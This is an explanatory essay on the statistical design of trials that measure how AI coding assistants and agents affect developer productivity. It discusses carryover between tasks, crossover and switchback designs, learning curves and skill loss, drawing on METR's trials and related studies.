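Later tasks may also build on code that AI helped write. If that code is harder to extend, AI-disallowed tasks that build on it take longer, and the trial overstates AI's benefit. The trial understates the benefit if the code is easier to extend.

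METR asked its developers for lists of relatively independent tasks, but also encouraged them to split large issues into pieces of two hours or less. Pieces of the same feature are likely to involve the same code, which would make them less independent. In METR's later trial, some developers said that the quality of their work differed between conditions, for example in the amount of documentation or testing. Such differences could affect their later tasks.

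*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of the code separately from the effect on the developer's knowledge. In the second phase of the experiment mentioned earlier, 75 new developers extended a recipe-search application without AI. Each was randomly assigned a version that another developer had worked on either with or without AI. Because the new developers hadn't written the code they received, their own earlier AI use couldn't explain a difference between the groups.

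Developers took a median of 136 minutes to extend AI-assisted code and 173 minutes to extend code written without AI. The 37-minute difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.56), and its 95% interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. The experiment found no sign that AI-assisted code was harder to extend, but it can't rule out a slowdown of about a fifth. It had only about a 17% chance of detecting a small effect.

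The researchers also fitted a model that adjusted for the first developer's skill in Java, the application's programming language. With it, they estimated a 76% probability that code from habitual AI users was faster to extend, but this fell to less than 40% when they started from pessimistic assumptions.

Several features of the experiment make its result less certain:

- The researchers didn't randomize AI use in the first phase. They gave AI to developers who preferred working with it, and this group included more Java beginners.
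- About half of the participants across both phases took breaks, so the researchers often had to rely on people's own estimates of their working time.
- Eighteen of the first-phase versions went to more than one new developer. Times for the same version may be alike, but the standard tests treated them as independent.

Most first-phase developers used code completion or chat in late 2024, so the result may not apply to coding agents. Two later studies tested agents, but had agents rather than people do the follow-up work. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents make three successive changes to real Python projects. For each later change, an agent started once from the human developers' code and once from its own earlier work. The share of tasks completed was 5.6 percentage points lower when agents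 started from their own work (interval 4.1 to 7.2).

Most of this disadvantage came from bugs. Two-thirds of the versions agents inherited from themselves already failed tests of earlier changes. When the inherited code passed all of those tests and didn't already solve the next task, the disadvantage disappeared. Human review would probably catch many such bugs in a trial like METR's.

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found that agents did worse when building on agent code than on human code, even when both passed the same existing tests. This happened in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 percentage points. The clearest predictors of failure were small differences in how the code checked inputs and handled errors. Existing tests may not cover such details, so both studies may have found subtly incorrect code rather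 than code that is hard to understand.

These studies measured whether agents succeeded, not how long people took, so they are weak evidence about AI-disallowed tasks. They do suggest that AI-allowed tasks could become harder as agent-written code accumulates. Less of this code would accumulate in a task-level trial, where AI is allowed on half the tasks, than if developers used AI on every task. This is another reason a task-level trial could overstate AI's benefit.

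### Fatigue and switching

Some of METR's developers said that working with AI took less effort. If so, a developer may start an AI-disallowed task fresher than if she had done the previous task without AI, and the trial will understate AI's benefit. If checking AI output is more tiring than writing code, the trial will overstate the benefit. METR's recruitment materials described up to about 40 hours of work over one to two months, so developers probably had time to rest between many of their tasks.

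With independent coin flips, about half of a developer's tasks have a different condition from the previous task, and she may need time to adjust. Suppose tasks take 100 minutes without AI and 80 with it, and she loses 20 minutes whenever she switches from using AI to working without it. Half of her AI-disallowed tasks include this delay, so they average 110 minutes, and AI's apparent time saving rises from 20% to 27%. If she instead loses 20 minutes whenever she switches back to using AI, AI-allowed tasks average 90 minutes and the apparent saving falls to 10%. If both switches cause delays, the errors mostly cancel and the apparent saving is 18%.

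In METR's 2025 trial, some developers used Cursor for AI-allowed tasks and a different editor for the rest. That could have slowed their AI-allowed work if they knew the other editor better. But among developers who used similar editors in both conditions, Becker and colleagues still found a 24% slowdown, so unfamiliar software probably doesn't explain the result.

### Why the order of tasks matters

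If task order is fixed before AI use is randomized, AI-allowed and AI-disallowed tasks are equally likely to come after a tiring task or late in the day. METR wrote in its recruitment notice that the trial would slightly randomize task order, but it dropped this plan and told the developers so before they started. It assigned tasks in batches, and developers then chose what order to do them in.

Developers could have saved their best hours for one condition. They could also have used AI to write a tool during one task, then used that tool on a task where AI wasn't allowed. Becker and colleagues received no reports of developers ordering tasks by condition to save energy, but they couldn't observe everyone's whole workflow and didn't rule out that this happened.

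Researchers could ask developers to commit to a task order before randomization, or reveal each task's condition only when the developer starts it. Both methods make the work less natural, since maintainers often rearrange tasks when something urgent comes up or a review is late.

A fixed order would also let researchers check for carryover, because the previous task's condition would also be random. They could compare AI-disallowed tasks that follow an AI-allowed task with those that follow another AI-disallowed task. In a trial the size of METR's, each group would have about 55 tasks. With the task noise estimated earlier for METR's data (a standard deviation of 0.62 on the log scale), the standard error would be about 0.12, and the check could reliably detect only time savings of 28% or more.

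Such a trial would probably miss a carryover of 10%. The check would also miss most lasting effects, such as changes in a developer's knowledge of the codebase, because nearly every developer has used AI after a few tasks.

### Working on something else while an agent runs

A coding agent can run long enough that a developer starts another task while she waits. Suppose she spends 10 minutes instructing an agent, the agent runs for 30 minutes, and she then spends 10 minutes checking the result. The same task would take her 40 minutes without AI. While the agent runs, she starts an AI-disallowed task that needs 60 minutes of work.

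If she records the whole 50 minutes for the AI-allowed task, AI seems to make that task take 25% longer. Her records for the two tasks then add up to 110 minutes, although she finished both in 80. If she records only the 20 minutes she spent working on the AI-allowed task, AI seems to halve its time.

Recording only active time avoids counting minutes twice, but it can still give a wrong estimate of AI's effect. If the interruption adds 10 minutes to the AI-disallowed task, that task takes 70 minutes instead of 60, and AI looks better because it slowed down the comparison task. Counting those 10 minutes toward the agent's task instead would bring its time to 30 minutes, a saving of 25%. But developers can't easily tell how much time an interruption has added.

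In 2025, METR told its developers to record only active time. They sometimes worked on several issues at once, but overlap while waiting for AI was probably a minor problem, because waiting was only about 4% of the time in recordings of AI-allowed work. One developer said larger changes took the AI a couple of minutes, and another said he spent his waiting time on Twitter, but one said he never waited more than about 20 seconds.

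By late 2025, the problem was more serious. METR reported that some developers had trouble saying how long a task had taken because they worked on unrelated tasks while their agents ran. It considered the times unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once, though it judged this less serious than developers' reluctance to work without AI. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) reports that many developers now use agents on several tasks at once.

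Measuring a developer's output over a whole week avoids having to work out how much time she spent on each task. But she then has to stay in one condition all week, which isn't possible when each task is randomized separately.

### Spillover between developers

Randomizing developers prevents a person's AI use on one task from affecting their own no-AI tasks, because each person works in only one condition, but one developer's AI use can still affect another developer's work. If a developer with AI passes on an answer from it to a developer without AI, both may work faster, and the trial will understate AI's benefit.

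Task-level trials can have this problem too. In METR's 2025 trial, two of the 16 developers worked on the same project, a JavaScript library called stdlib, and together completed 39 of the 246 issues. Developers in the trial also dropped three issues because someone else had already implemented them.

Code review can make a developer-level trial overstate AI's benefit. Suppose developers work 40 hours a week, and each pull request takes four hours to write and one hour for a colleague to review. Without AI, each developer completes eight a week. If everyone uses AI and it cuts writing time to 3.2 hours, each completes about 9.5, an increase of 19%.

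Now suppose only half the developers have AI but everyone shares the reviewing equally. Developers with AI complete about 9.8 pull requests and those without complete 7.8, so AI seems to increase output by 25%. The AI group's extra pull requests give the other group more to review and less time to write code.

Randomizing whole teams keeps most advice and shared code within one condition. It also fixes this problem if team members review only each other's work. Some spillover will remain if teams share a codebase or use outside reviewers.

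Team randomization makes the estimate less precise because people on the same team tend to have similar results. The design effect formula from the previous section applies here, with developers in place of tasks and teams in place of developers. Microsoft's teams had 6.2 people on average. With teams of that size, if differences between teams account for 10% of the variation in developers' results, the design effect is 1 + 5.2 × 0.1, or 1.52, so the trial needs about 50% more developers for the same precision.

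In the review example, randomizing individuals overstates the benefit by six percentage points. In a trial with 100 developers, the standard error may be larger than that, so randomizing teams could add more error than it removes. A company with thousands of developers has a stronger reason to randomize teams, because a larger sample reduces the standard error but doesn't remove the bias from spillover.

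## When does a crossover design work?

In the simplest crossover trial, half of the developers spend one block of time with AI allowed and then an equal block without it, and the other half do the reverse. Medical researchers call this an AB/BA design. According to *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis*, this design can be as precise as a trial with separate groups while using half as many participants or fewer. A crossover trial works well if the effects of one block fade before they can influence the next. This requirement is a problem for AI trials because what developers learn from AI may last.

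### How period effects cancel

Developers may be faster in the second block for reasons unrelated to AI, such as getting used to the study. Let π₁ and π₂ stand for these period effects, μ for the average task time without AI, and β for AI's effect. Let c be the carryover from a block with AI onto the no-AI block after it, and d the carryover from a block without AI onto the AI block after it. The expected times are then

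| Order | First block | Second block |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | μ + π₁ + β | μ + π₂ + c |
| No AI first | μ + π₁ | μ + π₂ + β + d |

For each developer, we subtract her average time without AI from her average time with it, which cancels her usual speed. The expected differences are

AI first: β + (π₁ − π₂) − c

No AI first: β − (π₁ − π₂) + d

The standard estimator is the average of the two. The period effects have opposite signs and cancel, which leaves

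estimate = β − (c − d)/2

A crossover design only works if the trial includes both orders, with some developers using the AI tool first and others using it second. *Chapter 12 Crossover trials* gives the example of a headache trial in which the weather changes between the two periods. If every patient took the drugs in the same order, no analysis could separate the effect of the drugs from the effect of the weather. The two orders also need equal weight. If 13 developers work in one order and 7 in the other, a plain average over all 20 still contains 30% of the difference between the periods.

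Suppose tasks take 100 minutes without AI and 80 with it, and everyone finishes each task 10 minutes faster in the second block. Developers who start with AI average 80 minutes with it and then 90 without it. Those who start without it average 100 minutes and then 70 with it. AI seems to save 10 minutes in the first group and 30 in the second, and the average of the two is 20, the true saving.

Now suppose developers who start with AI learn enough about the codebase to save 12 minutes on each later task without AI, so c is −12 and d is 0. Their second-block average falls from 90 minutes to 78, and AI seems to slow them down by 2 minutes. The overall estimate is a saving of only 14 minutes, because it includes half of the carryover. Carryover biases the estimate only when c and d differ. If d were also −12, the two errors would cancel, and the carryover would look like a larger period effect.

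Bland's *Cross-over trials* describes a drug trial in which this may have happened. Twenty people with Raynaud's phenomenon, a circulation disorder, recorded their attacks during two weeks on the drug nicardipine and two weeks on a placebo. Those who started with the placebo averaged 34.3 attacks on it and then 22.3 on the drug. Those who started with the drug averaged 24.0 attacks on it and then 25.0 on the placebo, as if the drug were still working.

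The crossover estimate is 6.5 fewer attacks on the drug, which Bland considers an underestimate. Data from the first period alone can't contain carryover from the trial, and they give an estimate of 10.3 fewer attacks. But this second estimate compares different people, and its p-value is 0.15, compared with 0.045 for the crossover estimate.

### Why a break can't undo learning

Drug trials try to prevent carryover with a washout period, during which participants take neither treatment. According to Bland, it should last at least three times the drug's half-life, which leaves at most an eighth of the drug. Researchers can also lengthen the treatment periods and take no measurements in the first part of each.

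Breaks and practice tasks can reduce some kinds of carryover in trials of AI tools. A few days off let tiredness fade, and a few uncounted tasks at the start of a block give a developer time to get used to a different editor. But if AI has shown her where a useful function is, she will still know after a month's break. A break long enough for her to forget it would also make her forget other things about the project, so the trial would no longer measure someone who knows the code well.

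### Grizzle's test for carryover

Grizzle proposed in 1965 that researchers should test for carryover before choosing an estimator. They first add each developer's two block averages together. The expected total contains β, π₁ and π₂ once in either order, so the totals of the two groups should differ only by c − d. If the difference is significant, the researchers discard the second block and compare the groups on the first. Otherwise they use the standard estimator. Hills and Armitage endorsed this two-stage procedure in 1979, and it became common.

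Freeman showed in 1989 that confidence intervals from this procedure can contain the true effect far less often than they should, because the carryover test and the first-block comparison both compare one group of developers with another. If the developers who start with AI happen to be fast, their total times are low, which looks like carryover. The researchers then analyze only the first block, where the same fast developers make AI look helpful.

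Suppose that in the earlier 16-developer example, AI has no effect, there is no carryover, and each developer does eight tasks per block. At the 10% threshold that researchers often use, the carryover test will wrongly indicate carryover in one trial in ten. In those trials, the first-block comparison shows a significant effect of AI about 42% of the time instead of 5%. This raises the procedure's overall false positive rate from 5% to about 9%.

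The test also misses most real carryover. With these 16 developers, it could reliably detect only carryover that cut task times by more than half. In the nicardipine trial, the test gave a p-value of 0.55, although the averages strongly suggest carryover.

Bland finds the case against the two-stage procedure persuasive and advises against using the test for carryover. He would instead consider whether carryover is plausible and, if a reliable estimate is needed, repeat the trial with washout periods. Neither alternating twice instead of once nor using a larger sample fixes the two-stage procedure. Senn reports in *Viewpoint* (2022) that researchers were still using it more than 30 years after Freeman's paper.

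### What software engineers do about carryover

Crossover designs are common in software engineering, where participants are scarce and differ a lot from one another. *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* (Vegas, Apa and Juristo, 2016) gives guidelines for using them. Besides carryover, it covers period effects, such as practice and exhaustion, and sequence effects, which arise when one order of treatments produces better results than the other. It recommends replacing simple significance tests with a mixed model that has terms for treatment, period, sequence and carryover, and a separate baseline for each participant.

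Frattini, Fucci and Vegas (2024) later reviewed 67 crossover experiments from 48 publications that cited the guidelines. None of the experiments followed the guidelines completely. Only two modeled carryover, six tested for it separately, and just over a third modeled period effects. Three had a washout period, which lasted 30 minutes in one and a day in another. The reviewers suspect that experiments in papers that don't cite the guidelines do even worse.

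Leaving period effects out of the analysis adds noise but no bias if equal numbers of people follow each treatment order. In the nicardipine trial, allowing for these effects changed the p-value from 0.056 to 0.045.

Carryover is a harder problem, and modeling it would help less than the 3% figure suggests. A two-period trial produces only four averages, one for each cell of the table above, so a model of them can include only one term besides those for the overall level, the period and the treatment.

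In the nicardipine trial, patients who took the drug first had 7.6 fewer attacks in total. If we attribute this to a preexisting difference between the groups, the estimated effect of the drug is 6.5 fewer attacks, whereas attributing it to carryover gives 10.3, the same as comparing the groups in the first period alone. Both models fit the averages perfectly, so we have to choose between them using knowledge about the drug. Frattini and colleagues note that the guidelines still accept an analysis that merely acknowledges carryover when it can't be separated from other effects.

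### Two studies of AI coding tools

In *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025), 20 students worked for 40 minutes with GitHub Copilot and 40 minutes with OpenHands, a coding agent, in random order. All used Copilot regularly, and none had used an agent before. Each student did the same type of task with both tools, such as fixing a bug in an existing project. Students solved 60% of tasks with the agent and 25% with Copilot (p = 0.02).

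Because the order was random, general improvement between the sessions shouldn't favor either tool on average. The analysis had terms for the tool and the problem but none for period or sequence, so if the split between the orders was uneven, the estimate could still have included some of that improvement.

Carryover may also have made the agent's advantage look too small, because a student who had watched the agent fix a bug might have done better with Copilot afterwards. But carryover is unlikely to have created the whole advantage. Only half of a difference in carryover enters the estimate, so it would have to change success rates by 70 percentage points to produce a 35-point gap.

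The students also spent less of their own time when using the agent (12.5 minutes) than when using Copilot (25.1 minutes). But these averages include only correct solutions, from about 12 students with the agent and 5 with Copilot, so they lose the main advantage of a crossover, which is comparing each student with herself. Because both conditions included AI, the study also can't show how either tool compares with working without AI.

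*Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and Arnrich, 2025) reports a four-day study in which 22 employees of the software company SAP attended sessions on the first and last days. Each session had six tasks, including coding, debugging and summarizing. Group A worked without Copilot in the first session and with it in the second, while group B had Copilot in both, so the study wasn't a full crossover.

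We can't separate the effect of Copilot from the effect of practice using group A alone, because everyone in it worked with and without Copilot in the same order. If both groups would have improved equally with practice, subtracting group B's change between sessions from group A's leaves the effect of Copilot. If Copilot helps everyone equally, this comparison has about twice the standard error of a full crossover with the same number of people. Any difference in carryover also affects the estimate by its full amount, rather than by half as in a full crossover.

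Nobody went from a session with Copilot to one without it, so the study can't show how using Copilot affects later work without it. Group A's first session wasn't free of such carryover either, since everyone had already used Copilot on two of three practice tasks. Between sessions, the researchers encouraged participants to use AI for at least an hour a day, which would add to any carryover instead of providing a washout.

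The researchers found no significant difference in task times between the two sessions or between the two groups, so they pooled all the data instead of subtracting one group's change from the other's. Like Grizzle's procedure, this uses a test with little power to decide whether to ignore a possible bias.

In the pooled data, tasks took about 36% less time with Copilot's chat alone than without Copilot, and 37% less with its code suggestions alone. If Copilot saved that much, the first session should have been slower by roughly a fifth, because half the developers worked without it. The researchers' test didn't detect this difference. Either the test was too weak to justify pooling the data, or Copilot saved much less time than the pooled analysis suggests.

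Practice may explain part of the apparent saving, since the researchers assigned work without Copilot only in the first session. The study laptop also had a German keyboard, which the US-based developers weren't used to. They may have typed faster by the second session, when everyone had Copilot, though Brandebusemeyer and colleagues argue that the keyboard affected all conditions similarly.

The developers also chose whether to use chat, suggestions or both, so differences between these uses may come from the tasks. Developers who tried both had often failed with one first. In a later paper on the same study, *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment*, Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues (2026) pooled the sessions again. They report that taking part made developers use AI more deliberately, which could affect the second session.

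Training before the first block can reduce such changes. *The Importance of the Correlation in Crossover Experiments* (Kitchenham et al., 2022) recommends training participants more intensively and tracking their improvement before the formal test begins. AI's effect also changes as developers gain experience with it, and training only partly solves this separate problem.

### From two blocks to one block per task

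Task-level randomization is a crossover with many short periods, one for each task. AI-allowed and AI-disallowed tasks are mixed throughout the study, so gradual changes, such as developers' growing familiarity with the study, affect both conditions about equally. But developers also switch conditions often, which creates more opportunities for short-lived carryover to distort the results.

Switchback designs lie in between, alternating the conditions every few days or weeks. A developer might have AI in weeks one and three but not in weeks two and four. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) cites a 1941 study by Cochran and colleagues that alternated the diets of dairy cows to see how much milk they gave. Cochran had already discussed the risk of carryover in 1939, according to *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025).

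The best block length depends on the kind of carryover. In the next table, each developer does 16 tasks. Before carryover, each task takes 100 minutes without AI and 80 with it, so the true saving is always 20 minutes. In one case, the first no-AI task after an AI task takes 20 minutes longer because the developer has to readjust. In the other, what she learns from AI saves her 12 minutes on every later task without it. In the designs with blocks, half of the developers start with AI.

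| Design | Estimated saving with a readjustment delay | Estimated saving with lasting learning |
|---|---|---|
| Developer-level randomization | 20 min | 20 min |
| Crossover, two blocks of eight tasks | 21 min | 14 min |
| Switchback, four blocks of four tasks | 24 min | 11 min |
| Task-level randomization | 29 min | 10 min |

Longer blocks help with both problems because developers switch less often and do more of the no-AI tasks before they have used AI at all. Only developer-level randomization completely avoids the bias from lasting learning.

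Researchers can remove the readjustment delay from the data by discarding the first task after each switch. This discards one of 16 tasks in the two-block crossover and three of 16 in the switchback, but almost half of the tasks in a task-level trial. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* studies this method, called a burn-in, for a single unit whose carryover fades gradually. Without a burn-in, the error can't shrink faster than the cube root of the number of periods grows, so halving the error takes at least eight times as many periods, instead of the usual four.

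Weekly blocks also suit coding agents better. Tasks that a developer works on at the same time are all in the same condition, so an agent running in the background doesn't interrupt a no-AI task. Some tasks will still run past the end of a week and mix the two conditions. Developers who know the schedule may also save tasks that suit AI for the weeks when they can use it. Assigning tasks to weeks before revealing the schedule would limit this.

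However, randomizing whole weeks provides fewer independent comparisons than randomizing separate tasks. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) notes that a switchback's precision depends on the number of assignments. If a developer is ill or has a deadline, all of her tasks that week may take longer. If she does four tasks a week and differences between weeks account for 10% of the variation in her task times, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.1, or 1.3. She would need about 30% more tasks to get the same precision as randomizing each task separately.

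The loss is much larger if everyone switches at the same time. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) warns that a switchback can have many observations but few independent assignments. Suppose a company gives all its developers AI in four of eight weeks, choosing one week at random from each successive pair. There are only 16 possible schedules, so the smallest two-sided p-value from a randomization test is 2/16, or 12.5%. The result can't be significant at the 5% level, however many developers the company has.

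A regular schedule can also line up with other routines, so *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) proposes blocks of random length. Many software teams plan their work in two-week cycles. If AI is available every other week, developers could always start new work in the weeks with AI and finish and review it in the weeks without. A company can also avoid this by putting half of its developers on the opposite schedule. The routine then affects both conditions equally and cancels out, as a period effect does in the two-block crossover.

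## How does learning to use AI tools change the measured effect?

In the examples so far, AI has the same effect on a developer's first task with it as on her hundredth. In practice, she may lose time at first, while she learns which tasks suit the tool, and save time later. A trial averages the effect over however much practice its developers get, so the result depends on the trial's length, its design and the developers' previous experience.

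### A hypothetical learning curve

Suppose that after h hours of use, AI's effect on log time is

β(h) = −0.20 + 0.40 × exp(−h/30)

A beginner's tasks take 22% longer with AI, because β starts at +0.20. As she practices, β approaches −0.20, which is an 18% saving. Every 30 hours of use closes 63% of the remaining gap, and AI starts to save her time after about 21 hours. Her average effect over the first H hours is

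average = −0.20 + 0.40 × (30/H) × (1 − exp(−H/30))

| Trial | Hours of AI use | Average effect | Effect at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-level, 40 hours of work | 20 | +10% | about 0% |
| Developer-level, 40 hours of work | 40 | +2% | −9% |
| Developer-level, 200 hours of work | 200 | −13% | −18% |

In the first two trials, everyone works 40 hours, but developers in the task-level trial use AI for only half that time. The trials' results differ by eight percentage points even with no noise and no effect of AI on the AI-disallowed tasks. A two-block crossover of the same length would also give each developer 20 hours of AI use, so it would also show a 10% slowdown.

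All three averages are correct for the amount of practice they cover. A company with high staff turnover might care most about the first few weeks. On this curve, a developer needs about 48 hours of use to make up the time she lost as a beginner. A company that expects people to use the tool for years would care more about the 18%.

The choice of design matters less when developers already have experience with the tool. If everyone had already used it for 50 hours, the two 40-hour trials would measure savings of 13.5% and 14.6%.

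Most trials cover only the start of the learning curve, unless they recruit people who already know the tool. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, note that controlled experiments typically measure performance within a single session. They cite a three-week randomized trial whose researchers recommended that later studies run for six months to a year.

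### What METR's data show about experience

Lack of practice was a possible explanation for the slowdown in METR's 2025 trial. Nearly all the developers had used AI models before, most for tens to hundreds of hours, but only 44% had used Cursor.

Becker and colleagues found little sign of a learning curve. AI slowed developers who had used Cursor before about as much as those who hadn't, and previous use of GitHub Copilot or web chatbots made no clear difference either. The slowdown stayed similar when the researchers excluded each developer's earliest AI-allowed issues, up to the first eight.

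Dropping early issues is a weak check because the average developer had only 8.5 AI-allowed issues, and the issues left after dropping eight all come from the developers who did the most of them. If 30 issues were left, the standard error would be about 0.13, assuming the task noise estimated earlier. On the hypothetical curve, with two hours per issue, the effect would fall from an average of +11% over the whole trial to about +4% after eight issues. That change is 0.07 on the log scale, about half a standard error, so the check could easily miss a curve this steep.

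The researchers also sorted issues by how many hours the developer had used Cursor, counting self-reported use before the trial and time spent on AI-allowed issues. They found no clear trend up to 50 hours. Only one developer had more than 50 hours, and this developer's issues seemed to take about 25% less time with AI allowed.

After the paper came out, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the study. AI seemed to slow this developer down. Adding their issues to the group with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience changes that group's estimate from a speedup of about 25% to roughly zero. METR described the correction in a footnote but left the original chart unchanged, to treat every developer's answers the same way.

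Neither version is good evidence about experienced users. Assuming 15 tasks per developer and the same task noise and effect variation as in the earlier example, estimates for individual developers have a standard deviation of about 0.37 on the log scale. If AI slowed developers by 19% on average and experience made no difference, one or two of the 16 would still appear to save at least 25% of their time. If an estimate from two developers showed no effect, its 95% interval would run from 40% less time to 67% more.

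To reliably detect a difference of 0.20 between experienced and inexperienced users, a trial would need more than 50 developers in each group. Even then, the difference might not come from practice, because nobody assigned experience at random. People who find a tool helpful keep using it, so they would build up more hours even if practice didn't improve their results.

The hours are also a rough measure of practice. They exclude any use of Cursor outside the trial's tasks after the trial began, and an hour of autocomplete counts the same as an hour of directing an agent. Becker and colleagues conclude that the results are hard to interpret, and that much more experience could plausibly lead to a speedup.

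### Practice or better models?

During a long study, developers may get better at using AI, companies may release better models, and developers may get worse at working without AI. Any of these would make AI look more helpful in later months, but they have different implications for an employer. Each new user needs practice to get better at using AI, whereas a better model can help everyone soon after its release, and getting worse at working without AI isn't a benefit.

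In *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) looked for the effect of practice in how people used its Claude models during one week in February 2026. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were about five percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation than newer users. The gap was about three points among people doing the same narrow kind of task, and about four when the comparison also accounted for the model, type of use and country.

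Since all the conversations took place in the same week, new releases can't explain this gap. But the two groups contain different people. Early adopters may be more technical, and those who signed up early and then gave up on Claude aren't in the data. Claude also judged which conversations were successful, and most of the conversations weren't about coding.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, instead followed the same 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. Their monthly pull requests rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and kept rising as they used it more. The researchers estimate that AI raised output to 1.51 times its previous level after three months, 1.55 after six and 1.99 after nine.

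These estimates avoid comparing enthusiastic users with reluctant ones, but better models arrived while the developers were gaining practice. The company's tool logs didn't record which model each developer used. The researchers tried to separate the effect of better models from that of practice by estimating a separate jump in output after each of three major Claude releases. As a check, they added a fake release in August 2025, and it seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones. They concluded that they couldn't distinguish the effects of new models from the general rise in AI use.

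The size of the increase is also uncertain. Two other methods, which compare each developer only with colleagues who hadn't started using AI yet, gave average increases of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He et al. argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time. They also warn that developers who submit more code accumulate more AI-written code, so heavy use may partly result from high output.

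Randomizing tasks doesn't separate the effect of practice from the effect of better models either. METR kept randomizing tasks while companies released new models, so the 19% slowdown it measured is an average over the models its developers used. The developers used a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 59% of the labelled recordings of AI-allowed tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 23%. Becker and colleagues also estimated the effect for each month, but January and May had so few tasks that the confidence intervals for those months extended past the edge of the chart.

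Ten of these developers took part in METR's second trial, which started in August 2025. METR estimated that their tasks took 18% less time with AI allowed, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. By then the developers had had months more to practice, and agents such as Claude Code and Codex had become common. Some developers were also holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The data can't show how much each factor contributed to the change from the first trial.

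To isolate the effect of practice, researchers need to compare developers who have had different amounts of it but are using the same models at the same time. They could randomly assign half of the developers to start using AI in March and the rest in June. In July, the first group would have had about four months of practice and the second about one. If each developer also did some tasks without AI, researchers could measure AI's effect in each group, and the difference would be the effect of three more months of use.

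That difference could still include some loss of unaided skill. It is also a difference between two groups of people, so reliably detecting a difference of 0.20 would again take more than 50 developers in each group.

### Do developers get worse at working without AI?

Suppose a task takes a developer 100 minutes with or without AI. After a year of heavy AI use, a similar task still takes her 100 minutes with AI, but 120 without it because she is out of practice. A task-level trial would find that AI cuts her time by 17%, although she hasn't become any faster. Becker and colleagues warned that this kind of skill loss could explain an apparent speedup among developers with a lot of AI experience.

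The 17% is the right figure for a manager who wants to know what would happen if the company took AI away tomorrow. Judging whether adopting AI was worthwhile instead requires a comparison with developers who never started using it, as in a long developer-level trial whose participants all begin without AI experience.

Most of the recent evidence is about people failing to learn skills rather than losing them. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a trial for Anthropic with 52 developers who had never used the Python library Trio. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. A random half had an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution to either task. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the library.

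Anthropic reports average quiz scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the others (p = 0.01), with the largest gap on questions about debugging. The AI group took about 23 minutes and the others about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). AI would have seemed to make little difference in a trial that measured only time.

Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched every screen recording and sorted the AI users into six groups. Three groups stayed mentally engaged, for example by asking the assistant to explain its code, and averaged 65% to 86%. The other three, which relied on it to write or debug the code, averaged 24% to 39%. The participants chose how to use AI, though, and with only about 26 people across six groups, these averages are imprecise.

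If these developers later had to use Trio without AI, those who had learned less about it would probably take longer. But the trial tested them right after they had spent less than an hour with a library that was new to them, so it can't show whether someone who has known a codebase for years gets slower at working on it.

Other studies give a similar picture, with similar limits:

- *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles without AI, let them ask for AI help in a middle phase, then tested them again without it. Those who had asked for help did worse once it was gone. Asking was voluntary, so people who struggled with the puzzles may have asked more.
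- *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. Among most users, stronger signs of AI use went with slower growth in skill. The researchers found no such pattern among users who had been on teams for elite international contests. This study wasn't an experiment either.
- *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that controlled experiments have repeatedly found better performance with AI but flat or lower performance without it afterwards, depending heavily on how people interact with the AI. It also stresses that this doesn't prove that AI is eroding learning on a large scale.

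None of these studies measured experienced developers' unaided speed on familiar code before and after months of AI use. One developer in METR's second trial compared going back to working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. That could equally describe lost skill or impatience.

Researchers can measure a loss of skill by testing developers without AI before and after, as in the puzzle experiment. In a developer-level trial, both groups would do the same kinds of AI-free tasks at the start and the end. If the AI group improved less, the difference would be the effect of AI on unaided skill. This design would require more hours of work from everyone, and the AI group would temporarily have to work without a tool it had got used to.

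A task-level trial has no group that never uses AI. If AI-disallowed tasks get slower during the study, the developers may have lost skill, but they may also be tired or have left their hardest tasks until last.

Developers probably don't lose much skill in a trial of a few weeks. Skill they lost before the trial may matter more. According to a 2026 figure cited by He and colleagues, over 70% of developers use AI daily. A trial that recruits such developers can compare their work with and without AI, but it can't measure what they could have done if they had never used it.

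### Training and run-in periods

Training before the trial gives developers experience with the tool without using up any of the trial's tasks. METR gave each developer a live 30-minute call, which also covered the study's procedures, and considered developers trained once they could prompt Cursor's agent to edit a file and could accept and undo its changes. It also sent some of them tips during the study after watching their recordings.

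Such training is cheap, but it mostly teaches people how to operate the tool rather than when to rely on it. Longer courses and continuing tips could teach more, but the trial would then estimate the combined effect of AI and that support, which may be larger than the effect at a company that only provides licences.

A run-in period is a stretch of ordinary work with AI before the measurements start. On the hypothetical curve, a 30-hour run-in would leave 37% of the gap between a beginner and a fully practiced user, and a 90-hour run-in would leave 5%. After 90 hours, the trial would measure a saving of about 17% or 18%, close to the long-run effect.

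But 90 hours is more than twice as long as each of METR's developers was expected to work in the entire trial. At $150 an hour, a run-in of that length for 16 developers would cost $216,000, while the 246 tasks cost about $74,000. The run-in would be much cheaper for a company whose staff can practice during their normal work.

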